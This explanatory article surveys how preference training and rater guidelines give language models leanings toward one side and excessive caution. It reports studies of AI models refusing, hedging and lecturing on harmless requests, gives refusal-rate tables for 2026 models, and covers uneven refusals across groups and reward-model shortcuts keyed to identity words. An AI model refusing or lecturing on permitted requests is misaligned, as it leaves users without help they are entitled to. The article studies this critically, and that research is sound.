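The formula predicts that retraining a model on preference pairs with balanced labels will not remove an existing leaning. If raters split 50–50, the two answers get equal scores, the factor $(0.5/0.5)^{1/\beta}$ is 1, and the starting odds stay the same. A model that favours group A nine times out of ten will continue to do so. At $\beta = 0.1$, about 55% of the labels would have to favour the other side to bring the model to even odds. Supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples can in principle remove the leaning, because it pulls the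 model towards the proportions in its examples.

Liu and colleagues started from eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of fine-tuning, on a mixture with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers, brought every version back to even. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on balanced data left them close to where they had started. The version trained only on Republican answers became roughly neutral once 70% of the DPO pairs favoured the Democratic answer.

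With GRPO, that version stayed on the Republican side even when every reward went to the Democratic answer. It probably almost never sampled a Democratic answer, so there was nothing to reward. When training ended with DPO and then GRPO, four of the eleven versions could not reach equal agreement with both sides under any final mixture. For the other two base models, the numbers were five and eight.

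A leaning that later training has reversed can also come back. Liu and colleagues took models that had first learned one party's answers and then switched to the other's, and halved the change that the last stage had made to their weights. In two-stage training, this switched about half of the answers back to the first party, but it switched at most 1% of answers in models whose two stages had favoured the same party. If a company withdraws a lopsided fairness clause and collects even-handed comparisons, its model may therefore keep the old leaning for some time, and two models that both pass a swap test may differ in how stable their behaviour is.

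### What passed to other models

Companies often train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues picked pairs of trained Llama models that leaned in opposite directions and had each model answer 5,000 non-opinion questions on pronoun puzzles, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these answers.

The two teachers' students differed in the same direction as their teachers, but much less. On the questions covered in the teachers' training, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on average and the students' by 1.5 to 5.6, depending on the student. A preference for certain option numbers can't fully explain the result, since the mathematics answers were free text. Still, the effect is small given that the teachers were built to disagree, and a mild leaning in an ordinary teacher might pass on too weakly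 to measure.

### When the paired answers hold the same values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that preference data usually doesn't shift a model's opinions considerably, though Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it can. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first by fine-tuning and then by preference optimisation, and tested them during training with 550 open questions on 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 judgements and agreed with 92%.

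Fine-tuning quickly set most of the stances. One of the two datasets, WildChat, consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of the run. The other dataset, Alpaca, contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Training on Alpaca raised support for immigration by 15 points and left neutrality almost unchanged.

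Neither dataset was built to teach opinions. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals by GPT-3.5 in the original conversations. The rules OpenAI applied to GPT-3.5 may therefore have shaped the stances of another model trained on its answers.

The researchers then trained models on two popular datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using three preference methods. The models' stances mostly stayed as they were after fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it. On UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for use with a reward model, and by 27 with SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. It rose by one point with DPO.

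They attribute the general lack of movement to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair took nearly the same stance. Most pairs differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a language model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained on those pairs, marking either the supporting or the opposing answers as chosen. With these pairs, DPO raised the WildChat-trained Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points or its opposition by 46, depending on which answers were marked as chosen. On abortion, the shifts were 84 and 90 points.

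PPO hardly moved the same model on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they found larger shifts when they weakened it. But the penalty can't be the whole reason, because its strength was 0.05, which multiplies any lead in score by 20 in the formula. The run probably ended well before the optimum, or the reward model had not picked up the difference in stance.

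The ranking of methods also varies. In models first trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points and DPO by 31. The paper prints identical shifts for Llama and Qwen in this setting, so one set is presumably a copying error, but the figures still show that PPO can change stances.

### When a fairness rule can act through preference pairs

The two studies fit together once the contents of the pairs are taken into account. Every DPO pair in Liu and colleagues' experiment set one group's answer against the other's, so every label carried information about which group to side with. Ordinary preference pairs seldom do. Suppose an answer's score is $aF + bS$, where $F$ measures how evenly it treats the parties, $S$ measures its style, and training has to find the weights $a$ and $b$. Since only the gap between the two scores counts, the label depends on

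$$a(F_1 - F_2) + b(S_1 - S_2).$$

If both answers are equally fair, $a$ drops out, and the reward model learns nothing about fairness from the label, however carefully the rater read the guideline.

In the case of the two colleagues, a fairness rule can affect how raters compare a blunt answer with a soft one, but it has little effect when both answers are soft and differ only in warmth. Which pairs raters see depends largely on earlier training, because developers often sample both answers from the model itself. If the people who wrote the model's example answers avoided naming a culprit, the model will mostly produce soft answers, and raters will rarely see a blunt one. In that case the rule affects the model through the example answers, and rewriting the instructions for comparisons may change little.

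A developer can create the missing contrast by having a model write both kinds of answer, as Bhatia and colleagues did. Even a few such pairs might have a large effect. In the formula, the lead in score depends on how raters split on the relevant pairs, not on the number of unrelated pairs. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, adding general-knowledge questions diluted the opinion data but did not remove the amplification.

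Neither study gave raters a fairness guideline. Liu and colleagues assigned the labels by formula, and the AI rater behind UltraFeedback scored answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The claim that a fairness rule acts mainly through pairs whose answers differ in fairness is therefore an inference from how the training works, though a well-supported one. A company could check its own case with fairly little work by sampling its preference pairs about disputes between people and counting those whose answers differ in how they treat the parties.

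## How a fairness rule can teach a model to favour one side

Even when two answers differ in how they treat the parties, a model can learn the wrong lesson from the raters' choice. For example, a rule written to stop a model from unfairly blaming women could lead it to excuse women who are clearly at fault.

A fairness rule could plausibly teach a model to favour one side in five ways. The labels may be uneven because the rule names only some groups, its examples all protect the same group, or raters use it to break ties. Even if every label is correct, the training prompts may never show a particular group at fault, or the reward model may base its scores on identity words instead of conduct.

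### Rules that name only some groups

Suppose a guideline tells raters to reject answers that show women in a bad light but doesn't mention men. Raters who follow it will mark down a blunt answer about a colleague's lateness only when the colleague is a woman. A model trained on their labels can learn to be blunt about men but not about women.

There is some experimental evidence that a guideline's wording affects the labels raters give. Balagopalan and colleagues' raters flagged more items when they looked for listed features than when they gave a verdict. The idea that such labels then teach a model to take sides is only proposed. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of constitutions, one that stressed the needs of people with disabilities may have reduced disability bias, but a model that stereotypes a group less doesn't necessarily favour it. A direct test would train two models under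 rules that differ in one clause, such as "do not demean women" and "do not demean women or men".

### Even-handed rules with one-sided examples

OpenAI's rule on equal standards applies equally to everyone, but in its example of the two identical proofs, Maria loses half a mark and Mike doesn't. That marking is wrong under both "give equal work equal marks" and the narrower rule "don't mark women down". A second example in which Mike lost the half mark would rule out the narrower reading.

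Raters learn from examples. Parmar and colleagues' question writers copied patterns from the examples they saw, and the AI models Mishra and colleagues tested followed relabelled examples more readily than rewritten definitions. These findings are consistent with this route, but neither study concerned fairness, and nobody in the experiments learned to favour a group.

### Raters who use the rule to break ties

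Raters often have to choose between answers that seem equally good. Suppose they see no difference in quality in 30% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest. If the late colleague is a woman and they settle every tie in favour of the soft answer, because it seems safer under the fairness rule, they choose that answer in 65% of comparisons. If the late colleague is a man and they settle ties at random, they choose it in 50%. Training can enlarge a gap of this size. A developer could prevent this by letting raters record ties and leaving those pairs out of training.

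*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that principles don't specify in advance how to weigh them against each other in borderline cases, so raters decide by their own interpretation. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each of 21 principles favoured, using pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and another safety dataset. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither answer.

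When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, the human choice most often matched the ones about rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. It usually went against the principles about being helpful and protecting free speech. This is consistent with concerns about discrimination deciding close cases, but it isn't evidence that a written rule did so, because the raters never received these principles and were only asked to pick the more harmful answer. They also went against the principles in 28.9% of the cases where the principles agreed, which suggests a lot of noise in their labels, in GPT-4o's judgements or in both. Raters' choices can also match a principle against racism and sexism in many conflicts without favouring women over men.

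Buyl and colleagues also checked whether trained models ranked the principles as the raters had. On their measure, 0% means the same order and 50% is the average for two unrelated orders. Two reward models trained on the human choices scored 14% and 21%, so they had learned much of the raters' ranking. Two language models trained against such reward models scored 71% and 44%, close to their scores before that training, so they seem not to have picked up the raters' priorities. However, the researchers tested the language models by asking them to compare answers, while the training had taught them to write answers. The data are therefore consistent with the tie-break route as far as the reward model, but the step from there to the language model is only a proposal.

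### When one group is never at fault

Suppose a developer worries that a model is unfair to women and collects disputes in which a man has wronged a woman by being late, taking credit for her work or breaking a promise. Raters correctly choose the answer that says the man was at fault. The model can't learn from these labels whether to judge by conduct or side with the woman, because both rules lead to the same answer in every dispute.

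The table shows which answer each possible rule would choose. In the last row, the blunt answer blames only the man.

| Dispute | Judge by conduct | Side with the woman | Always name one culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was late, she was on time | Blunt | Blunt | Blunt |
| She was late, he was on time | Blunt | Soft | Blunt |
| Both were late | Soft | Blunt | Blunt |

If the training data contains only disputes like the one in the top row, all three rules fit every label. Adding the exchanged pair, in which she was late, rules out siding with the woman. To rule out always naming one culprit, the developer also needs disputes in which both people were at fault.

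The Bradley-Terry formula shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose an answer's score is $aC + bW$, where $C$ is 1 if the answer puts the blame where the facts put it and $W$ is 1 if it is the more favourable answer for the woman. When he was late, the blunt answer has both features and the soft one has neither, so the blunt answer leads by $a + b$. If raters choose it 90% of the time, training can establish only that

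$$a + b = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2.$$

When the woman was late, the blunt answer is still the accurate one, but the soft answer now favours her. The blunt answer's lead is then $a - b$, the reward for accuracy minus the reward for favouring the woman. If $a$ is 2.2 and $b$ is 0, the reward model gives the blunt answer a 90% chance of winning. If the values are swapped, the chance is 10%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. Another ten thousand disputes with a man at fault would make the estimate of $a + b$ more precise, but would not show how much of the sum comes from each term.

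Exchanged pairs supply the missing equation. If raters choose the blunt answer 90% of the time when she was late too, $a - b$ is also 2.2, so $b$ must be 0. If they choose it only 60% of the time, $a$ is about 1.3 and $b$ is about 0.9. Exchanged pairs therefore resolve the ambiguity, but they can't correct a double standard among the raters.

### What decides when exchanged pairs are missing

Disputes that don't mention anyone's sex, such as one about "my colleague and I", can help. In these, $W$ drops out and the label depends on $a$ alone. If raters choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, $a$ must be about 2.2, so $b$ must be about zero. A large, mixed dataset may be much safer than a small one about wronged women. This assumes that the model applies one standard everywhere, but it could learn a separate one for disputes that mention gender.

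Without such help, the feature that is easier to detect tends to have more influence on the score. In this simple formula, training that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally, because the two features always appear together. The model then scores the blunt and soft answers equally when she was late. If the signal for who benefits is twice as strong as the signal for who was at fault, it ends up contributing four times as much to the score, because its weight grows faster and multiplies a stronger signal. The blunt answer's chance of winning then falls to about 21%. A single word can reveal that someone is a woman, while working out who was at fault may require comparing dates. That difference probably matters less for a capable model that detects both easily.

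Earlier training also affects which rule a model learns from fine-tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, published by Anthropic, Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained two models on different documents about how they should behave. One set of documents explained a liking for certain cheeses by their affordability, and the other by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese preferences, and each model generalised to the value in its own documents. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) likewise trained models on mathematical examples that fitted several rules, and used a plain statement of the intended rule as an extra training signal to steer the models towards it.

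These results suggest that developers could train a model on the text of a fairness rule as well as on the labels the rule produces, but this may not be enough. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was later trained in reasoning. Those documents differed from Li and colleagues', so the two findings don't contradict each other, but a developer shouldn't count on training on documents to make up for the missing pairs.

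The algebra proves that such data doesn't determine which rule a model learns, and the cheese experiment shows models resolving a similar ambiguity in different ways. It is less clear whether real preference data is ambiguous in this way. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted how often 50 identity terms appeared in the prompts of HH-RLHF. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part, where crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part. Some groups therefore appear disproportionately in hostile prompts. But a group targeted by abuse isn't necessarily in the right in a quarrel, and the audit didn't count who was at fault. The data is consistent with models learning to take sides this way, but this has not yet been shown.

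### Identity words as a shortcut

The shortcut through identity words has the most direct evidence of the five routes, at least in reward models. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of comments from Reddit advice forums, using upvotes to decide which comment counted as better. They then presented two copies of the same comment, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". On legal questions, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B picked the "woman" version about 90% of the time. It picked "I am black" over "I am white" about 79% of the time.

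Such a preference can outweigh quality. When the better of two comments from a human resources forum began "I am a man" and the worse one began "I am a woman", the same type of model chose the better comment only 47% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The leaning seems to have come from the Reddit data, because the base models started with different preferences and ended with similar ones. The experiment shows that reward models can learn this shortcut, but it didn't test whether a fairness rule causes it, since no fairness guideline was involved. Comments without any identity statement scored lowest, so part of the effect may be higher scores for personal openings, though this wouldn't explain the gap between women and men. The identity statement also described the person giving the advice, so a reward model could favour advice from women without siding with a woman in a dispute.

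Kumar and colleagues largely removed the shortcut with a version of the exchanged pairs. For each original pair, they added three copies with randomly chosen identity statements attached to the answers and left the label unchanged, so identity carried no information about which answer had won. The gap between "I am a woman" and "I am a man" shrank to nearly zero, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. Training with gender statements also made accuracy less sensitive to statements about race, although training on race directly worked better. The method assumes that identity should never change the label, an assumption that would be wrong for a dispute about maternity cover.

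### Shortcuts that work against the protected group

A shortcut can also hurt the people whom a harmlessness rule is meant to protect. Suppose crowdworkers try to provoke insults against Muslims, and in 1,000 pairs only one of the two answers contains the word "Muslim". In 800 of them, raters reject that answer because it is insulting. A reward model that relied on the word alone would give it a score of

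$$\ln\frac{200}{800} \approx -1.4.$$

The raters objected to the insults, but the labels also fit a rule against mentioning Muslims. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that toxicity classifiers have often learned to link identity terms with harm. To separate the two rules, the data would have to include good answers that mention Muslims.

HH-RLHF may have few preferred answers that mention the group a prompt is about. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 answers that raters had chosen as the more harmless. Only about 12% refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% failed to answer, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. An answer that fails can be preferred without mentioning the group. When Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset,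 the racial leaning they had found in the Reddit data reversed, and "I am white" tended to score higher than "I am black", although the results were noisy.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched for such effects in ten public reward models. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model scored "blacks" about as low as "killers", and another scored "homosexuals" lower than "jihadists".

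One-word answers are odd, and a person might also object to a racial group as the reply to that question, so the researchers compared the reward models with volunteers on a website that asks people to rank things, people and concepts. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers weren't a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

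The low scores for identity words are well documented, but their cause is unproved. Christian and colleagues think the words probably score low because they appear disproportionately in rejected answers. A further search supports this indirectly, since "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to questions about both the greatest and the worst thing ever. A reward model that had learned simple hostility should have scored the word highly as an answer to the question about the worst thing, so the result looks more like avoidance of the word. The base models may also contribute, because reward models built on the same base model scored words more alike than their benchmark rankings would predict.

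### Dialects and opinions

A reward model can disadvantage a group even when no identity word appears. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans and Canadians. They used software to convert 1,843 standard test items into it. On average, the models agreed with the original preferences four percentage points less often on the converted items, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 gave higher scores to the mainstream English versions, even when the user's prompt was in African American Language. Using these models to train an assistant would therefore push it to reply in mainstream English.

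On texts written by people, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant difference. The converted texts may therefore have lost points partly for sounding unnatural. But the human texts came mostly from Twitter and had no prompts, so they were unlike what these models normally score. Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of African American Language in preference data explains part of the drop in accuracy. If so, the problem again comes partly from missing examples, here of a dialect instead of a kind of dispute.

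Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 groups in American opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models agreed most with people from the American South and those with less formal education, which doesn't look like the result of rules that favour a standard list of protected groups. A model can also share a group's opinions without favouring that group, and Elle didn't compare the reward models with their base models, so the cause is unknown.

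The seven models had no common pattern of stereotypes. On the bias benchmark BBQ, some tended to choose stereotyped answers and others "unknown". Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly changed which opinions it favoured. A developer who finds a leaning in a reward model is therefore unlikely to remove it with an instruction and will probably have to change the training data.

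### Effects on groups outside the rule

A rule about one attribute can also change how a model treats people who differ in another, which researchers call bias spillover. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (February 2026), Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das used DPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 7,694 preference pairs drawn from BBQ's gender questions. Half of these questions can be answered from the text, and the right answer to the rest is "unknown". The researchers then tested the models on BBQ's other attributes, including age, race, religion and disability.

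Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. But accuracy fell significantly in all three on questions about physical appearance where the right answer was "unknown". Llama also got worse on "unknown" questions about sexual orientation and disability.

The result for appearance is the strongest because it recurred in all three models. The decline for disability only just reached significance in one model, and with so many comparisons it could be chance. Some of the gains are also less impressive than they look, because Mistral often failed to answer in the required format before training, and training raised its number of valid answers by about 4% to 11%, depending on the attribute.

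The results on this benchmark therefore show spillover, but it is uncertain whether they bear on side-taking. The models may just have become more likely to name a person, which would raise accuracy when the text gives the answer and lower it when it doesn't. Accuracy also doesn't show which person they named when they were wrong. If they mostly named the person the stereotype suggests, they became more biased about appearance, but if they named either person equally often, they only became overconfident.

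## How harmlessness rules produce refusals, hedging and lecturing

Harmlessness rules can also make models too cautious, so that they refuse, hedge or lecture. This is the best-documented case of a guideline having a stronger effect than intended, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how their instructions to raters contributed to it.

### Anthropic's first assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate rating tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, and training then treated the less harmful one as better. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

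Many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. To get a very good harmlessness score, a model probably only had to recognise a risky request and give a reply like "I can't answer that".

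The second task also made conversations worse as they went on, because whichever answer a worker picked became the next turn. The conversations rarely contained a thoughtful reply to a hostile user, so the models learned what to avoid but not what a good answer looked like. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training.

Later that year, for the tests in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Under this instruction, the harmlessness score of a model trained on the old human labels fell late in training. The researchers suspect the model was becoming increasingly evasive, which the old labels had rewarded and the new instruction penalised.

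The models trained on AI labels were almost never evasive, but too much training made them respond harshly or use stock phrases. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewarding models for explaining their objections reduced refusals, but some explanations turned into lectures.

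### Why a one-sided rule favours refusing

A refusal is almost never harmful in itself, so raters who check only for harm will give it a perfect mark whether or not the request was dangerous. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt of this kind for an AI judge. The judge has to consider whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care", and then answer yes or no to whether the response is harmful.

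Suppose a user asks which of two colleagues was at fault for a late report, and the one who was late is a woman. The judge estimates a 5% chance of harm from the blunt answer and none from "I can't take sides between colleagues." If the score is one minus the chance of harm, the refusal scores 1.00 and the blunt answer 0.95.

That small lead of 0.05 in reward can greatly increase refusals after training. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is set at $\beta = 0.01$, the low end of the usual range, the best solution multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{0.05/0.01}$, or about 148. A model that originally refused this question 10% of the time would then refuse it 94% of the time.

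Counting usefulness changes the result. Let $U$ be an answer's usefulness, $H$ its chance of being harmful and $k$ the weight on harm:

$$\text{score} = U - kH.$$

If the blunt answer has a usefulness of 0.8 and the refusal 0.1, the blunt answer scores higher as long as the weight $k$ is below 14. For a dangerous request, where a full answer is just as useful to the user but has a 90% chance of being harmful, refusing scores higher once $k$ is above about 0.8. Any weight between these values gives the right result in both cases, so the developer doesn't need to find an exact balance. The range is narrower if the judge overestimates harm. If it assigns the blunt answer a 30% chance of harm, $k$ has to stay below about 2.3.

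The same reasoning applies to hedging. A caveat can lower the chance that a judge calls an answer harmful, and it carries no penalty if nobody checks whether the answer is useful. The printed prompt also encourages caveats by counting advice without modesty as a harm.

### GPT-4's vague instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model sometimes behaved badly after training on human feedback where "instructions to labelers were underspecified". An early version also refused innocuous requests and hedged too much. The report does not show that vague instructions caused this excess caution.

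Some versions of an OpenAI model hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. This treats women's right to vote as open to debate, though a cautious rater might find an answer that avoids taking sides harmless. OpenAI said such hedging can worsen stereotypes or demeaning harms.

OpenAI tried to correct excessive caution by penalising it directly. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to sort each answer into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. OpenAI also had models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, then checked that GPT-4 didn't refuse them.

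In the example rubric in OpenAI's report, the model refuses by apologising and saying it can't help, without giving reasons. Anthropic's test raters were instead told to prefer answers that explained the harm. OpenAI's style makes lecturing less likely, but it also gives the user less information about what they could ask instead.

### Splitting a vague rule into small statements

Mu, Helyar and colleagues, who developed this approach at OpenAI, give an example in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) of what raters do when instructions leave gaps. When ranking answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred the ones with a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

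The researchers sorted requests by the response they called for: a short refusal, a gentler refusal for people at risk of self-harm, or full help. They then split the rules for a good response into true-or-false statements about the response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgmental language. For a request that the model should refuse, a refusal without judgment ranks first, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and compliance ranks last. For a safe request, a response that fails to help ranks last.

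A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer. The total score adds these estimates, each with its own weight $w_i$, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\phi_i.$$

To find the weights, the researchers generated four answers of different quality for each prompt, then minimised the loss $\max(0,\, 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$ over pairs of these answers. The loss is zero only when the better answer scores at least one point higher. For example, if the ordinary reward model gives a refusal of a safe request 2.0 points and a helpful answer 1.8, the loss is 1.2. A weight of −1.2 on the statement "refuses" would lower the refusal's score to 0.8 and the loss to zero.

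To tune the grader's instructions, the researchers needed 518 answers labelled by people. Accuracy also depended on the grader's size: the largest model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%. Even a large grader could keep its benchmark score under a reworded rubric while misjudging other material.

Members of the research team compared three trained models without knowing which was which:

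| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human labels thus wrongly refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the model trained with rule-based rewards. But the rule-based model also produced disallowed content in 2.7% of its answers, while the model trained on human labels produced none. Mu and colleagues combine the two measures into an F1 score that weights them equally, which gives the rule-based model 97.1 and the human-label model 91.7. A developer who considers a percentage point of unsafe answers five times as bad as a point of wrongful refusals should prefer the human labels.

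The first model that the researchers trained on human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. Its raters knew the policy well and had detailed scoring instructions. The instructions required them to collect diverse answers, but didn't specify what share of safe requests should have a refusal among those answers for the raters to mark down. Only a third had one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The resulting reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers.

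These safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal, then retrained the model to produce the version in the table. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's account, because the researchers changed the data and saw the behaviour change. It traces the refusals to a gap in the instructions about which answers to collect, since the rules for judging those answers were already detailed.

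According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a further change, built into GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to either comply or refuse makes its response depend too much on how a request sounds. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

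The new method judges the answer instead of the request. Each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

With the numbers from the dispute above, the blunt answer scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and the bare refusal scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For the dangerous request, a full answer with a safety score of 0.1 gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, slightly less than a bare refusal. A refusal that also offers a useful and safe alternative might score 0.5, so training would encourage the model to offer one.

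To test the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training and ran them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. With the new method, answers were safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless ones. In a separate comparison on illicit topics, human reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30% of the time. The rest were ties. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's.

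Part of the gain in helpfulness may come from advice the user didn't ask for. On the four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1, while safety education or "general well-being guidance" scores 2 even if it doesn't help with the task. If the judge used in training scores responses similarly, the method discourages bare refusals but could still reward a short lecture when the model can't help.

### Refusals of harmless requests in 2026

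Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on public refusal tests in August 2026. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused in its own words. XSTest, an older set, is easier than the other two and includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
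|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The models have largely stopped refusing questions that merely contain an alarming word. The higher refusal rates come from prompts designed to look dangerous, so ordinary users are wrongly refused less often than those rates suggest.

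Many refusals also come from outside the model. A separate filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Rewriting the rater guideline wouldn't change those blocks, so an investigator has to separate them from the model's own refusals before blaming training.

Refusals also depend heavily on the topic. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless prompts in 92% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42%. Across the full set, which includes riskier prompts, Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the time, while Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time. Framing the same prompts differently raised Nova Pro's rate to 87%.

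*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Yet in the model's system card, Anthropic reported very low rates of wrongful refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's filters would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution", though less often than Fable 5's did at launch. Much of the remaining caution therefore seems to be deliberate and aimed at particular dangers, unlike the accidental caution of 2022.

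### Unequal refusals

Models also refuse hostile requests about some groups more often than about others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 hostile requests with a blank for the target and filled the blank with 41 groups. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, which are all old models now. In one example, a model refused to write stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French.

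On average, the models most often refused requests targeting transgender people, Mexicans, Jews and Muslims, and less often refused those targeting men, Americans or Christians. GPT-4o's refusal rate did not differ significantly by gender. All these requests were hostile, so under a symmetric rule the models should have refused them for every group. The fault is therefore that they protected some groups too little. Raters who applied a group-specific rule could have produced this pattern, but so could a reward model that reacts to identity words. The study didn't examine how the models were trained.

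Extra caution about a group can hurt the people it is meant to protect. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* warns that a classifier may accept a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but label the same story unsafe if the characters are queer.

Tests of bias can miss such differences. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found uneven refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, though the size of the effect, and whether it appears at all, varies by model. The paper points out that evaluations can't detect uneven refusals if they discard refusals before scoring. In a swap test that does this, a model could blame the late man, decline to judge the late woman and still pass.

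## Overcompensation in hiring and other decisions about people

Overcompensation is easier to test for in job applications than in quarrels, because a researcher can give two candidates the same qualifications, change only their group, and count how often each is chosen. The base version of many open models is also public, so the researcher can check whether a preference existed before post-training.

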